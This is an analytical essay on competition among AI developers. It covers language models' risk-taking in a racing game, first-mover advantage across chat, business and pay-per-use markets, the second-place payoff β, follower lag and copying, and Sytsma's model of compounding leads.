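In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the game and compared seven of them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

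A model could have a similar average to people and still play differently. Pham and colleagues grouped games by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 followed one of two. GPT-5.4-nano had the average closest to the human one, but more than half of its games fitted none of the eleven patterns.

The effect of falling behind also differed between models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 85 percent of the time in any position. When the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, GPT-5-nano took more risks in the lead than in last place. This may be only because players who often choose Unsafe move faster and end up in front.

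Changing the prompt's description of the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured risk preference had almost no relation to how they played.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B, in detail. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those about how a move changes the state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. The seven models in the comparison may do better, but their choices alone cannot show that they were weighing the prizes.

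### An experiment that would vary the second prize

Both experiments fixed the first prize at 100 units and the second prize at 0, so they did not test whether a larger second prize would make people or models more careful. A direct test would keep the other rules the same and randomly assign pairs to games with a second prize of, say, 0, 25, 50 or 75 units.

The payoffs suggest the effect could be large. Suppose the maximum risk is 60 percent and the rival always chooses Unsafe. With no second prize, a player who also always chooses Unsafe will tie and earn 27.2 units on average, after allowing for setbacks, while a player who always chooses Safe will earn 5.4. If the second prize is 50, and tied players share the combined prizes of 150, the unsafe player earns 37.2 and the safe player 55.4. Always choosing Safe becomes the better of these two strategies once the second prize exceeds about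 27. If people were just as reckless with a second prize of 75, their behavior would have more to do with copying rivals or wanting to win than with the prize gap.

Two changes would make the test more relevant to AI. At present, only the winner can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can choose Unsafe at no risk. A setback that wiped out both players' earnings would be closer to a catastrophe. The experimenters could also tell some players the exact second prize and let others guess it from the results of past games. That would show whether people overestimate the prize gap, as the biologists did, and whether knowing the true gap makes them more careful.

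### What carries over to AI companies

The biologists' β of 0.79 cannot serve as an estimate for AI. Two differences suggest that β is lower for AI companies. A scientist pays nothing to cite a second paper, whereas a customer who pays for one AI model may not want another, and a second solution of the same protein is useful as a check on the first. Another difference suggests that β is higher, because a later AI model can be better or cheaper than the first, while the second paper on a protein has little new to report.

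The biologists' figure also comes mostly from short delays between teams that had both finished their work, so it is weak evidence about an AI developer that falls a year behind.

The effect of mistaken beliefs is more likely to carry over to AI races, because an AI developer must also decide how long to wait without knowing what it would gain by coming second. Structural biologists misjudged this badly, even though there had been more than a thousand such races in their field and the results were public. AI companies have far fewer past races to learn from, although they can watch their rivals' releases more closely.

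Scientific races differ from AI races most in the harm that haste can do. Another team can redo a poor protein structure, but the damage from a dangerous AI system may be irreparable. A second-place payoff large enough to keep haste tolerable in structural biology could therefore be too small for AI.

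## First-mover advantage in the market for frontier AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and for a few months it had almost no competition. Alex Atallah, who later founded OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, recalled that "everybody was just assuming" the market would be winner-take-all, as quoted by Contrary Research. Four years later, ChatGPT is still the most popular chatbot. But Anthropic, which released its first chatbot three and a half months after OpenAI, has more paying customers than OpenAI in a large sample of US businesses.

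### What counts as a first-mover advantage

A first-mover advantage is a lasting gain from arriving earlier rather than from having a better product. Measuring it exactly would require comparing two histories of the same company, with the same model, money and access to customers, one in which it releases before its rival and one in which it releases after. The advantage is the difference in the company's profit between the two histories once both companies are selling. The prize gap also includes what the leader earns while it has the market to itself.

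A leader may owe its position to something other than moving first. If programmers choose Anthropic's Claude because it writes better code, Anthropic's advantage is a better product. Google can put its Gemini chatbot on Android phones, an advantage in distribution that it had long before the race began. Capital is harder to classify. Google's cash came from search advertising, but investors gave OpenAI much of its money after ChatGPT had become famous. Whatever OpenAI gained from the extra money that this fame attracted is part of its first-mover advantage.

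Lieberman and Montgomery described three main mechanisms in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988). A pioneer can keep a technological lead, for example through experience or patents. It can secure scarce assets, such as materials or good locations, before its rivals. Its customers may also face switching costs or prefer to stay with a brand they know works. Network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it, can add to these advantages.

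The mechanisms apply unevenly to the three main ways of selling AI:

| Mechanism | Chat apps | Business subscriptions and contracts | Model access sold by usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological lead | Many users barely notice it | Matters for hard tasks such as coding | Matters, but lasts only months |
| Scarce assets | Default places on phones, mostly in the hands of older companies | Computing power | Computing power |
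| Switching costs | Saved conversations and settings | Staff training, security reviews, links to internal systems | Low, unless a developer has tuned its software to one model |
| Habit and brand | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Network effects | Weak, since friends can use different chatbots | Some, through shared workspaces | Some, through tools built for popular models |

The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) similarly lists network effects, lock-in and default placement as risks in consumer and business applications. For the underlying models, it lists the high cost of training, reputation and what developers learn from users' data. Arriving early should therefore matter most for chat apps and least for pay-per-use access to models.

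### Chat apps

ChatGPT received about 76 percent of worldwide visits to generative AI websites in June 2025, two and a half years after its release. By May 2026 its share had fallen to about 53 percent, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026*, while Gemini's had risen from under 9 percent to 27 or 28 percent. The decline seems to have stopped since then. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives ChatGPT 56.6 percent of visits to the seven largest chatbots in October, Gemini 24.7 percent and Claude 11.7 percent.

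ChatGPT kept its users even as its share fell. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that ChatGPT sessions were largely flat from July 2025 to June 2026 and then began to grow again. Sessions across six chatbots rose 37 percent in the year to September 2026. Much of the followers' gain therefore came from new use of AI, which is easier to win than use that is already a habit.

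Few people use several chatbots. According to Similarweb figures reported by Salience, ChatGPT has an audience of 494 million people, Gemini 310 million and Claude 86 million. About 29 million people use all three, which is a third of Claude's users and 6 percent of ChatGPT's. Most people who started with ChatGPT have probably never compared it closely with its rivals, as one would expect if habit and brand protect the first mover.

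How far behind the followers are depends on what one counts:

| Measure | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Gemini relative to ChatGPT | Claude relative to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | May 2026 | 1.1 billion | 662 million | 60% | 22% |
| Web visits | October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 44% | 21% |
| Web and app sessions | September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 13% | under 13% |

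The user counts come from the research company Sensor Tower, as reported by Something Inc., and the session counts from the marketing company Graphite. Web visit counts exclude mobile apps, which Graphite estimates account for 83 percent of ChatGPT use. Monthly user counts don't measure how much each person uses a chatbot. Epoch AI, a research group, found that ChatGPT's app users spent 17 minutes a day in the app in November 2025, compared with about 11 for Gemini's.

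None of these measures is revenue. Heavy users see more advertisements and are more likely to pay for a subscription, so sessions may be a better proxy for revenue than the number of users. If so, second place in consumer chat is worth much less than the user counts suggest.

### Business customers

The order is different among businesses. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to US firms, counts how many of its customers pay each AI developer. Anthropic passed OpenAI in May 2026, by 41 percent to 39, according to *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). By October, Anthropic had 44.8 percent and OpenAI 40.6, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026).

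A firm can pay more than one developer, so a latecomer can win a business customer without persuading it to leave the pioneer. In October, 56.8 percent of the firms paid for some AI product. The shares that paid Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4 percent, so at least 28.6 percent of the firms, or half of those that bought any AI, must have paid both.

These counts are a weak guide to revenue. Ramp counts any payment during the month, as Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026*, so a firm with one subscription counts the same as one that spends millions. Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Technology companies are also overrepresented among Ramp's customers, and the sample omits large corporations that manage their spending through other providers.

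Revenue nevertheless supports the same conclusion. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses after Anthropic's coding tool became popular. Anthropic had planned to reach $30 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026 and did so eight months early. Several corporate technology leaders told Axios they were avoiding long commitments to one model so they could switch when a better one appeared.

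Anthropic's success with businesses does not show that arriving early is worthless, because Anthropic was late to sell language models but early to release a coding agent. OpenAI began selling access to its models in 2020, almost three years before Anthropic. But Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software, in February 2025, about two months before OpenAI's comparable Codex tool. By April 2026, OpenAI was quickly reducing Anthropic's lead in coding agents.

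The order of developers could change again. The share of Ramp's customers that paid xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, to 6.3 percent. The average price of a million tokens (units of text, roughly a short word each) fell by 21 percent in a month, so a developer can keep its customers and still earn less from them.

### Model access sold by usage

Software companies can also connect their programs to a model and pay for each token. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied this market with data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. On OpenRouter, Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at 50 percent in early 2025. Google's share reached just over 40 percent by mid-year, and xAI's rose quickly after the company released a cheap coding model in late August.

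Individual models lost their positions even faster. The ten most popular models of December 2025 had about 60 percent of usage that month, up from about 30 percent in September and none in February, before any of them had been released.

The most capable model is overtaken more often than it used to be. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led a combined benchmark index for about a year. Demirer and colleagues found that new leaders appeared more often from April 2024, and with smaller improvements. An OECD measure introduced in 2025 tracks which developers offer the best performance for a given price. The number of these developers rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer typically stays in the group for only a few months.

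A developer's new model does not necessarily take customers from its rivals. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model grew, while use of the main OpenAI and Google models hardly changed. Grok Code Fast 1, xAI's coding model, gained a large share within a week, helped by a coding app that offered it free. Use of its leading competitors stayed on trend, so its share came mostly from growth in the market. The study followed usage for only 20 days after each launch, so it would miss customers who took longer to switch.

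Most firms also rely on one model at a time. By mid-2025 about half of the Azure customers used several models in a month, up from a quarter two years earlier, but most of those firms still gave more than 90 percent of their usage to one model. Demirer and colleagues think firms were mainly experimenting with the others. When a firm changes its main model, the new supplier may therefore gain nearly all of the firm's usage.

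The clearest sign of a first-mover advantage comes from OpenRouter's study of how long users stay with a model. About 40 percent of the people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active five months later. People who started later stopped sooner. OpenRouter's explanation is that developers build software around the first model that solves their problem and then have little reason to switch.

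This advantage fades, however. If users kept leaving at the same rate, about 17 percent a month, only 11 percent would remain after a year. The first users may also be more committed customers who would have stayed with any good model. Still, the finding suggests that if rivals solve the same problems during a developer's safety delay, the developer misses its chance to win the customers most likely to stay.

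The market as a whole has become less concentrated. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal firms. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that this index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly equivalent to going from two equal firms to five. The markets for individual uses are more concentrated. In the data of Demirer and colleagues, programming and health had indexes between 3,000 and 5,000, and translation had an index of almost 8,000. A developer that specializes in one use therefore faces a larger prize gap than the index for the whole market suggests.

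Cheap latecomers have gained a large share of usage but a much smaller share of revenue. Models that anyone can download and run processed 25 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025, and 69 percent in a 2026 snapshot by the investor Tunguz. Demirer and colleagues found that such models were about 90 percent cheaper than closed ones of similar ability. If that price gap still holds, their 69 percent of tokens would account for about 18 percent of spending.

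### Four late arrivals

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is the closest real case to a safety delay by a company that could have been first. Anthropic says in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic* that training ended that summer, about three months before ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, so it held the model back for six months to a year.

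Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called the decision to delay Claude's release "very commercially expensive", as Tech Newsday reported in *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). Perrigo thinks it probably cost the company billions of dollars. Claude had only 1.6 percent of chatbot web traffic in May 2025 and 8.9 percent a year later, according to PPC Land. Anthropic lost the chance to become the best-known name in consumer AI and has not regained it, but it became the leading AI provider among Ramp's business customers.

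Anthropic waited partly to avoid starting an arms race, NDTV reported from the same interview. In the earlier formula, this would lower the rival's hazard of arriving rather than make Anthropic's own system safer. That benefit ended when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic says it began offering Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

Google opened its Bard chatbot to the public on March 21, 2023, a week after Anthropic released Claude. Google had announced LaMDA, a conversational model, almost two years earlier. Bard's successor, Gemini, had only 5.7 percent of chatbot web traffic in early 2025, according to AIgazine, but its share had more than quadrupled by October 2026. Tokenfeed credits Google's control of Android, while Axios points to a period when Gemini models outperformed OpenAI's. Both distribution and quality could explain the recovery, and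 market share data alone are not enough to separate their effects.

Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard launched within a week of each other, almost equally far behind ChatGPT. Google went on to win more consumers, and Anthropic became especially strong among businesses. Their delays cannot explain this difference, so it must come from their products, their distribution or the customers they chose to pursue.

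A late arrival can gain millions of users quickly but may not keep them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model in January 2025, 26 months after ChatGPT and about four months after OpenAI had previewed o1, the first widely available model trained to reason at length before answering. Within weeks DeepSeek had 8.5 percent of chatbot web traffic. Its share had fallen to about 4 percent by the spring of 2026, and its US app lost 23 percent of its monthly users between June 2025 and May 2026. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek's share peaked at 20 percent in mid-2025. Some of its users left and later came back, apparently because they had tried other models and preferred DeepSeek's.

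Meta released a separate chatbot app in April 2025, 29 months after ChatGPT, although it had already built an assistant into its social networks. In 2025 its Llama models had a small share of OpenRouter usage, and Llama 4 Maverick never acquired a group of loyal early users. Meta AI's monthly app users in the United States grew by 435 percent between June 2025 and May 2026, faster than those of any other chatbot in Salience's comparison. The app was only two months old when that period began, so the increase is a poor measure of how far Meta has caught up.

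### A withheld model in 2026

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra risked much less than Anthropic's did in 2022, because OpenAI already had an established business and other models to sell. In October, the share of Ramp's customers paying OpenAI did not change. Their spending on OpenAI's tokens grew 2.1 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for Anthropic's.

One month of data is too little to show a lasting loss. Outsiders also cannot test an unreleased AI model, so it is hard to say when a rival matches it. But the October figures fit a model in which a lab keeps part of its income whether it comes first or second. An established company that delays its next release risks losing some sales and customers, while a start-up that withholds its first product risks never having any.

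### Why market shares are not β

β compares what one company would earn in first and second place, while market data compare two different companies. Let R be the follower's income divided by the leader's. Let Q be what the follower would have earned by coming first, divided by what the actual leader earned. Then

R = βQ.

Suppose, for illustration, that income is proportional to monthly users, so R is 0.6 for Gemini. If Google would have done as well as OpenAI by coming first, β is also 0.6. If its phones and search engine would have brought it twice as many users as OpenAI, Q is 2 and β is 0.3. For Claude, R is about 0.2. Anthropic had roughly 50 employees in 2022 and might have gained less from an early lead than OpenAI did. If it would have done half as well as OpenAI, β is 0.4.

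The order of entry is not random, so Q is unlikely to be exactly 1. OpenAI may have come first partly because it was better at turning research into products, which would have helped it from second place too. If so, comparing it with its followers exaggerates the advantage of being first. Google may have been slow because it had a profitable search engine to protect, but its search profits later helped it catch up. A comparison that ignores this understates the advantage of being first.

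The best-known latecomers are the ones that succeeded. If one counted every latecomer, the average second-place payoff would be close to zero. By December 2025, 85 organizations had models on OpenRouter, and those ranked sixth to tenth had 1 to 3 percent of usage each. Despite Microsoft's strong distribution, Microsoft 365 Copilot lost 31 percent of its US app users in the year to May 2026. But a developer that could release first and chooses to wait has better prospects than the average latecomer. Its position is closer to Anthropic's in 2022 than to that of a company that has never built a leading model.

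Market growth helped the followers. Suppose a pioneer has a market to itself for a year, then splits sales evenly with a follower for the next three. If the market does not grow, the follower earns 60 percent as much as the pioneer over the four years. If it grows by 70 percent a year, the follower earns 83 percent as much, because the first year's sales are a small part of the total. Visits to generative AI websites grew by 70 percent in the year to May 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. In a market that has stopped growing, a latecomer would have to win more of its customers from the leader.

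Releasing a model late is also different from developing it late. DeepSeek had to build a reasoning model after OpenAI had shown that one was possible, whereas Anthropic had a finished system in 2022 and could keep improving it while it waited. The later product may then be better than the one the company would have released first, which would raise V2. But a company that waits has no revenue from the model to spend on computing power and learns nothing from customers. If early leads begin to reinforce themselves, as in some forecasts of AI-driven research, companies will lose more by waiting than they did from 2022 to 2026.

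### The range of β

Among chat apps, the most-used follower gets about 0.1 to 0.6 times as much use as ChatGPT, depending on the measure. Differences in distribution and quality could move β in either direction, so the data don't justify a narrower range.

In Ramp's sample of businesses, Anthropic has 1.1 times as many customers as OpenAI. β would be 0.55 if coming first would have given Anthropic twice as many customers as OpenAI, and 1 if it would have given Anthropic only 10 percent more than OpenAI. A range of 0.5 to 1 is reasonable, but it is based largely on one company's success.

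The market for model access sold by usage is more like a series of short leads than a single prize. Suppose a developer has 40 percent of usage during the four months of each year when its model is the best, and 20 percent during the other eight. These shares lie within the ranges Demirer and colleagues found for the largest and second-largest developers. If a rival takes the lead for all four of those months in one year, the developer keeps 75 percent of the usage it would otherwise have had that year, and 92 percent over three years. This puts β between about 0.75 and 1, provided that losing one lead does not make it harder to win the next.

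The table applies these ranges to the formula for the price of delay. It uses a rival's hazard of 10 percent a month, as in the earlier examples, and omits discounting.

| Part of the market | Plausible β | Loss from the first month of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chat apps | 0.1 to 0.6 | 4 to 9% of V1 |
| Business subscriptions and contracts | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 5% |
| Model access sold by usage | 0.75 to 1 | 0 to 2.5% |

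These ranges cover only commercial income. Anything else that a company would keep whether it finished first or second, but would lose in a catastrophe, raises its β.

In the earlier worked example, with a 20 percent initial risk of catastrophe, delay became worthwhile at a β above 0.775. This threshold is within the ranges for business customers and model access, but above the range for chat apps. If a company sells in several parts of the market, its overall β is the average of its β values, weighted by what first place is worth in each part. For example, if chat apps account for 40 percent of that worth with a β of 0.4, and business sales account for 60 percent with a β of 0.9, the overall β is 0.7. Because this is below 0.775, the company would release immediately, whereas a company with only the business sales would wait.

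## Whether a follower catches up

The estimates of β for the AI market come largely from companies that started late and caught up. If followers stop catching up, second place will be worth less and each month of delay will cost more. The catch-up value is the part of V2 that depends on catching up. It equals V2 minus what the same company would earn if it had to repeat all of the leader's work.

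### What a follower can learn or copy

Some of this value comes from published research and from open models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The OECD says open-source development has lowered the cost of entry. It counted 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024.

A follower can also hire the leader's staff, who know unpublished details such as which experiments failed. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. If the leader sells access to its model, a follower can collect the model's answers to many questions and train its own model on them, a method called distillation.

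Computing power gets cheaper over time. In Gan's scenario, a lab's computing power doubles every six months, so a lab that starts the same work a year later has four times as much.

A follower also avoids dead ends. If ten approaches look equally promising and only one works, the leader will need five or six tries on average to find it, while a follower that knows which one works needs only one. Even knowing only that success is possible can help, as it did for the organizations that could have built a transistor in the late 1940s.

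A developer that delays a finished system gains less from copying than a newcomer does, because it has already done most of the research. It can still learn how customers use a rival's product and what goes wrong with it. The delay may also slow developers who are further behind, because they cannot train on the answers of an unreleased model.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI measures lags with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open model and found the latest date when the leading model at the time was not significantly better. By this method, open models were four months behind closed ones on average. The rule is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in as few as 5 percent of resampled data sets. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher,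 the lag grew to six months.

The difference in scores, which averaged 8 points, supports the longer figure. Epoch AI found that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

Lags are hard to measure precisely because scores rise in jumps when companies release new models. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5 (150.0 in August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5 in November 2025). Kimi was eight months behind if measured from GPT-5's release and five if measured from Gemini's. Interpolating linearly between the two gives a lag of about seven months. The commentator scaling01 prefers to fit trend lines for this reason in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*.

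The choice of test matters too. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks. Eight of them are private, so developers cannot train their models on those questions. Other comparisons cover a single skill. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a UK government institute tested models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar comparison and a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

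| Follower and leader | Measure | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch's index | 3 | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | Epoch's index | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open and closed models | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 | *How far behind are open models?* |
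| Open and closed models, August 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 | Semafor |
| Open and closed models, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | about 7 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and US models since 2023 | Epoch's index | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

The true lag is probably toward the upper end of these figures. Open models do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Leading companies also hold back some of their best models, so those models have no public scores.

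### Whether the lag is shrinking

The lag between open and closed models, measured in months, is not clearly shrinking. Epoch's average rose from three months to four, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

By contrast, China seems to be catching up, judging by scores. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed US models by 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily, a state newspaper, put the gap at about 3 percent in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

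A small difference in scores can still mean a long lag. On Epoch's index, the 8-point gap between open and closed models was about 5 percent of the leading score but represented seven months of progress. Scores also bunch together when a test becomes too easy for the best models. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in November that the Chinese lag might grow to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

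The nearest follower matters more than the average one to a leader considering a delay. In April 2026, the best OpenAI model on Epoch's index was about three points ahead of the best models from Google and Anthropic. That gap is less than three months of progress and within the margin of error. A leader with a seven-month lead over open models may have almost no lead over its closest rival.

The chance that some follower catches up also depends on how many followers there are. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading US companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Because independent hazards add, ten distant followers that each have a 1 percent monthly hazard of catching up are together as great a threat as one follower with a 10 percent monthly hazard.

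### How copying narrows the prize gap from both ends

Easy copying raises V2, because the follower spends less and has a better product. It also lowers V1, because the leader must share its customers or cut its prices. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026.

Suppose first place is worth 100 and second place 20 when copying is impossible. If copying adds 30 to the follower's payoff and takes 15 from the leader's, first place is worth 85 and second place 50. The prize gap falls from 80 to 35, and β rises from 0.2 to 0.59. If the rival's hazard is 10 percent a month, the first month of delay lowers the leader's expected payoff by 4.1 percent of V1 instead of 8 percent, before discounting.

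But copying can also help the rival arrive sooner. If it doubles the rival's hazard in this example, the loss from the first month of delay returns to 8.2 percent. Easy copying reduces the loss from delay only if the higher second-place payoff outweighs the rival's faster arrival.

Catching up on a benchmark also doesn't guarantee much income. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the attention it attracted. They think the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 are different because they can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. A follower's payoff may jump when its model becomes good enough for a profitable use, even if it is still the same number of months behind the leader.

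### When each company would rather go second

If copying is easy enough, second place can be worth more than first. Suppose developing a new kind of system costs 60 and brings the pioneer 100 in sales, for a payoff of 40. A copier sells only 70 but spends 15 on development, so its payoff is 55 and β is 1.375. Each company would then prefer the other to go first.

The race then becomes a war of attrition. Suppose two identical companies can each start at any time, and a copier can follow immediately, as in Reinganum's model. By waiting another month, a company postpones its payoff, which costs rV1. If its rival starts with hazard h, waiting also brings an expected gain of h(V2 − V1). In the equilibrium where both behave alike, these amounts are equal, so

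h = r/(β − 1).

At this hazard, the price of delay in the earlier formula, λ(1 − β) + r, is zero. With a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month and a β of 1.375, the average wait before either company starts is 75 months. If copying costs 25 instead of 15, β falls to 1.125 and the average wait falls to 25 months.

The payoffs change once a lab has finished its own system. It can't recover the 60 it spent on development, so it compares 100 from releasing first with 70 from releasing second. Its β is now 0.7, and it has a reason to release before its rival. Easy copying can therefore discourage labs from starting a project without making them willing to delay release once they finish. Waiting to start doesn't make anyone's system safer either, unless the labs use the time for safety research.

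Leading AI companies do not behave as if they were in a waiting game. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Chinese developers are closer to the copier's position. Bloomberg Intelligence says they take a leaner approach that may sacrifice some performance, while US labs spend heavily on chips. But export controls may leave the Chinese companies little choice, so their behavior is weak evidence that they prefer to come second.

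### If every lab published its findings

Gan studies an extreme form of copying in which every lab publishes its capability research at once. All the labs then work from the same frontier and arrive together, so a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize no longer depends on its speed.

Full publication also removes the other reason to hurry in Gan's main model, which is that each lab disregards the danger it creates for its rivals. With a shared frontier, one lab's research moves all three labs forward. One lab's extra effort changes both the danger and the arrival date by a third as much as the same effort by all three would. Because both effects are a third as large, the lab weighs the danger against an earlier arrival as the three labs would jointly.

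The labs therefore slow to the pace they would choose together. In the baseline, they devote an average of 0.06 percent of their computing power to capability research, compared with 50 percent in the race. If only the contest for the prize disappeared and the labs kept separate frontiers, they would devote 0.33 percent.

Gan names three ways in which real releases fall short of this ideal:

- A lab that publishes late keeps a head start until it does. With Gan's baseline numbers, a lead of four months would multiply its odds against a rival by 1.35.
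- A lab can keep some research private and use it to get ahead.
- Foreign rivals can read the findings too, and the model leaves them out. Limiting publication to domestic labs would require some way to keep foreigners from getting access.

The result also determines only the total amount of research, not how much each lab does. Like the rest of Gan's model, it assumes that labs devote constant shares of their computing power to capability and safety research and earn nothing from customers during the race. Research has no separate cost, so no lab tries to save money by leaving the work to others. If it did, full publication could produce the waiting game described above.

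Today's open models are far from Gan's ideal, because the leaders keep their best work private while the followers publish. According to Epoch AI, US developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023, and the leading models in its 2026 comparison were closed. When followers publish, they help other followers but do not remove the leader's head start. Publishing a model also spreads dangerous abilities because, as Semafor notes, users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

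### When a small lead compounds

Past technological leads usually faded. Rivals eroded Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors, according to a newsletter summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study from the US research organization RAND. The study examines what would have to be true for AGI to break this pattern. It considers a race between two economies rather than two companies.

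Sytsma tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in their hardware. Better AI encourages wider use, which generates experience and data that improve the AI. Wider use also raises income, which pays for more hardware. But the follower copies the leader's technology and the leader runs out of new places to use AI, which both work against these loops.

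If hardware is plentiful and the initial advantages have faded, two equations describe the contest. Let T be the technology gap and D the gap in use, both in logarithms:

change in T per year = f₁D − c₁T

change in D per year = f₂T − c₂D

Here f₁ measures how much the technology gap widens because the leader learns from wider use, and f₂ how much better technology widens the gap in use. The rates at which the two gaps close on their own are c₁ and c₂. A small lead compounds if

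f₁f₂ > c₁c₂,

and otherwise the follower catches up. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, both gaps close at a rate of 0.25 a year, and f₁ and f₂ are 0.05 and 0.1. The product of the feedbacks is 0.005, well below 0.0625, so the lead fades. In another, the gaps close at 0.2 a year but both feedbacks are 0.9. Their product is 0.81 against 0.04, and the lead grows even though each gap would shrink if the other were zero.

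When hardware is scarce, the leader cannot use its AI as widely as it would like, and growth depends on how much of its extra income goes into hardware. Let g be the strength of that link and c₃ the rate at which the hardware gap closes. If investment responds quickly, a lead compounds when

f₁g > c₁(c₃ − g).

A hardware shortage can therefore determine whether the lead lasts. In Sytsma's example of a stable gap, f₁ is 0.2, f₂ is 0.4, g is 0.05 and the closing rates are 0.15. The first condition would hold if hardware were plentiful, and the lead would compound. When hardware is scarce, the second condition fails (0.01 against 0.015), so the lead slowly fades.

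### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and a wide range of values for the feedbacks. The follower caught up in about 21 percent of them. In another 28 percent, the lead compounded so slowly that the leader's income after 20 years averaged 1.3 times the follower's. In the remaining 51 percent, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's.

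The length of the head start had almost no effect on whether a lead compounded, but it affected how large the gap became. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 percent.

These shares depend on the values Sytsma chose to try, so they are not probabilities. The most important value is the rate at which a technology gap grows or shrinks by itself. Sytsma drew it evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50 a year, so it is positive in five-eighths of the runs, and in those runs a technology lead compounds from the outset. Runs with a positive rate account for 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached a hundredfold gap. Roughly 78 percent of them reached that gap, compared with about 5 percent of the other runs.

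A follower that waits too long may be unable to recover. Sytsma tested a package of measures that slowed the leader's research and restricted its hardware once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases where technological progress was not self-reinforcing, but in only 12 percent of cases where it was.

Some of the model's assumptions favor the leader. It assumes that AI can completely replace human labor, and that the share of the gap the follower can copy in a given time does not grow as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if this share did grow, a runaway lead would level off at a very large but finite size. The model also assumes that AI systems work reliably and never escape control, so it does not cover the catastrophe that a safety delay is meant to prevent.

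### How AI research by AI could change a lead

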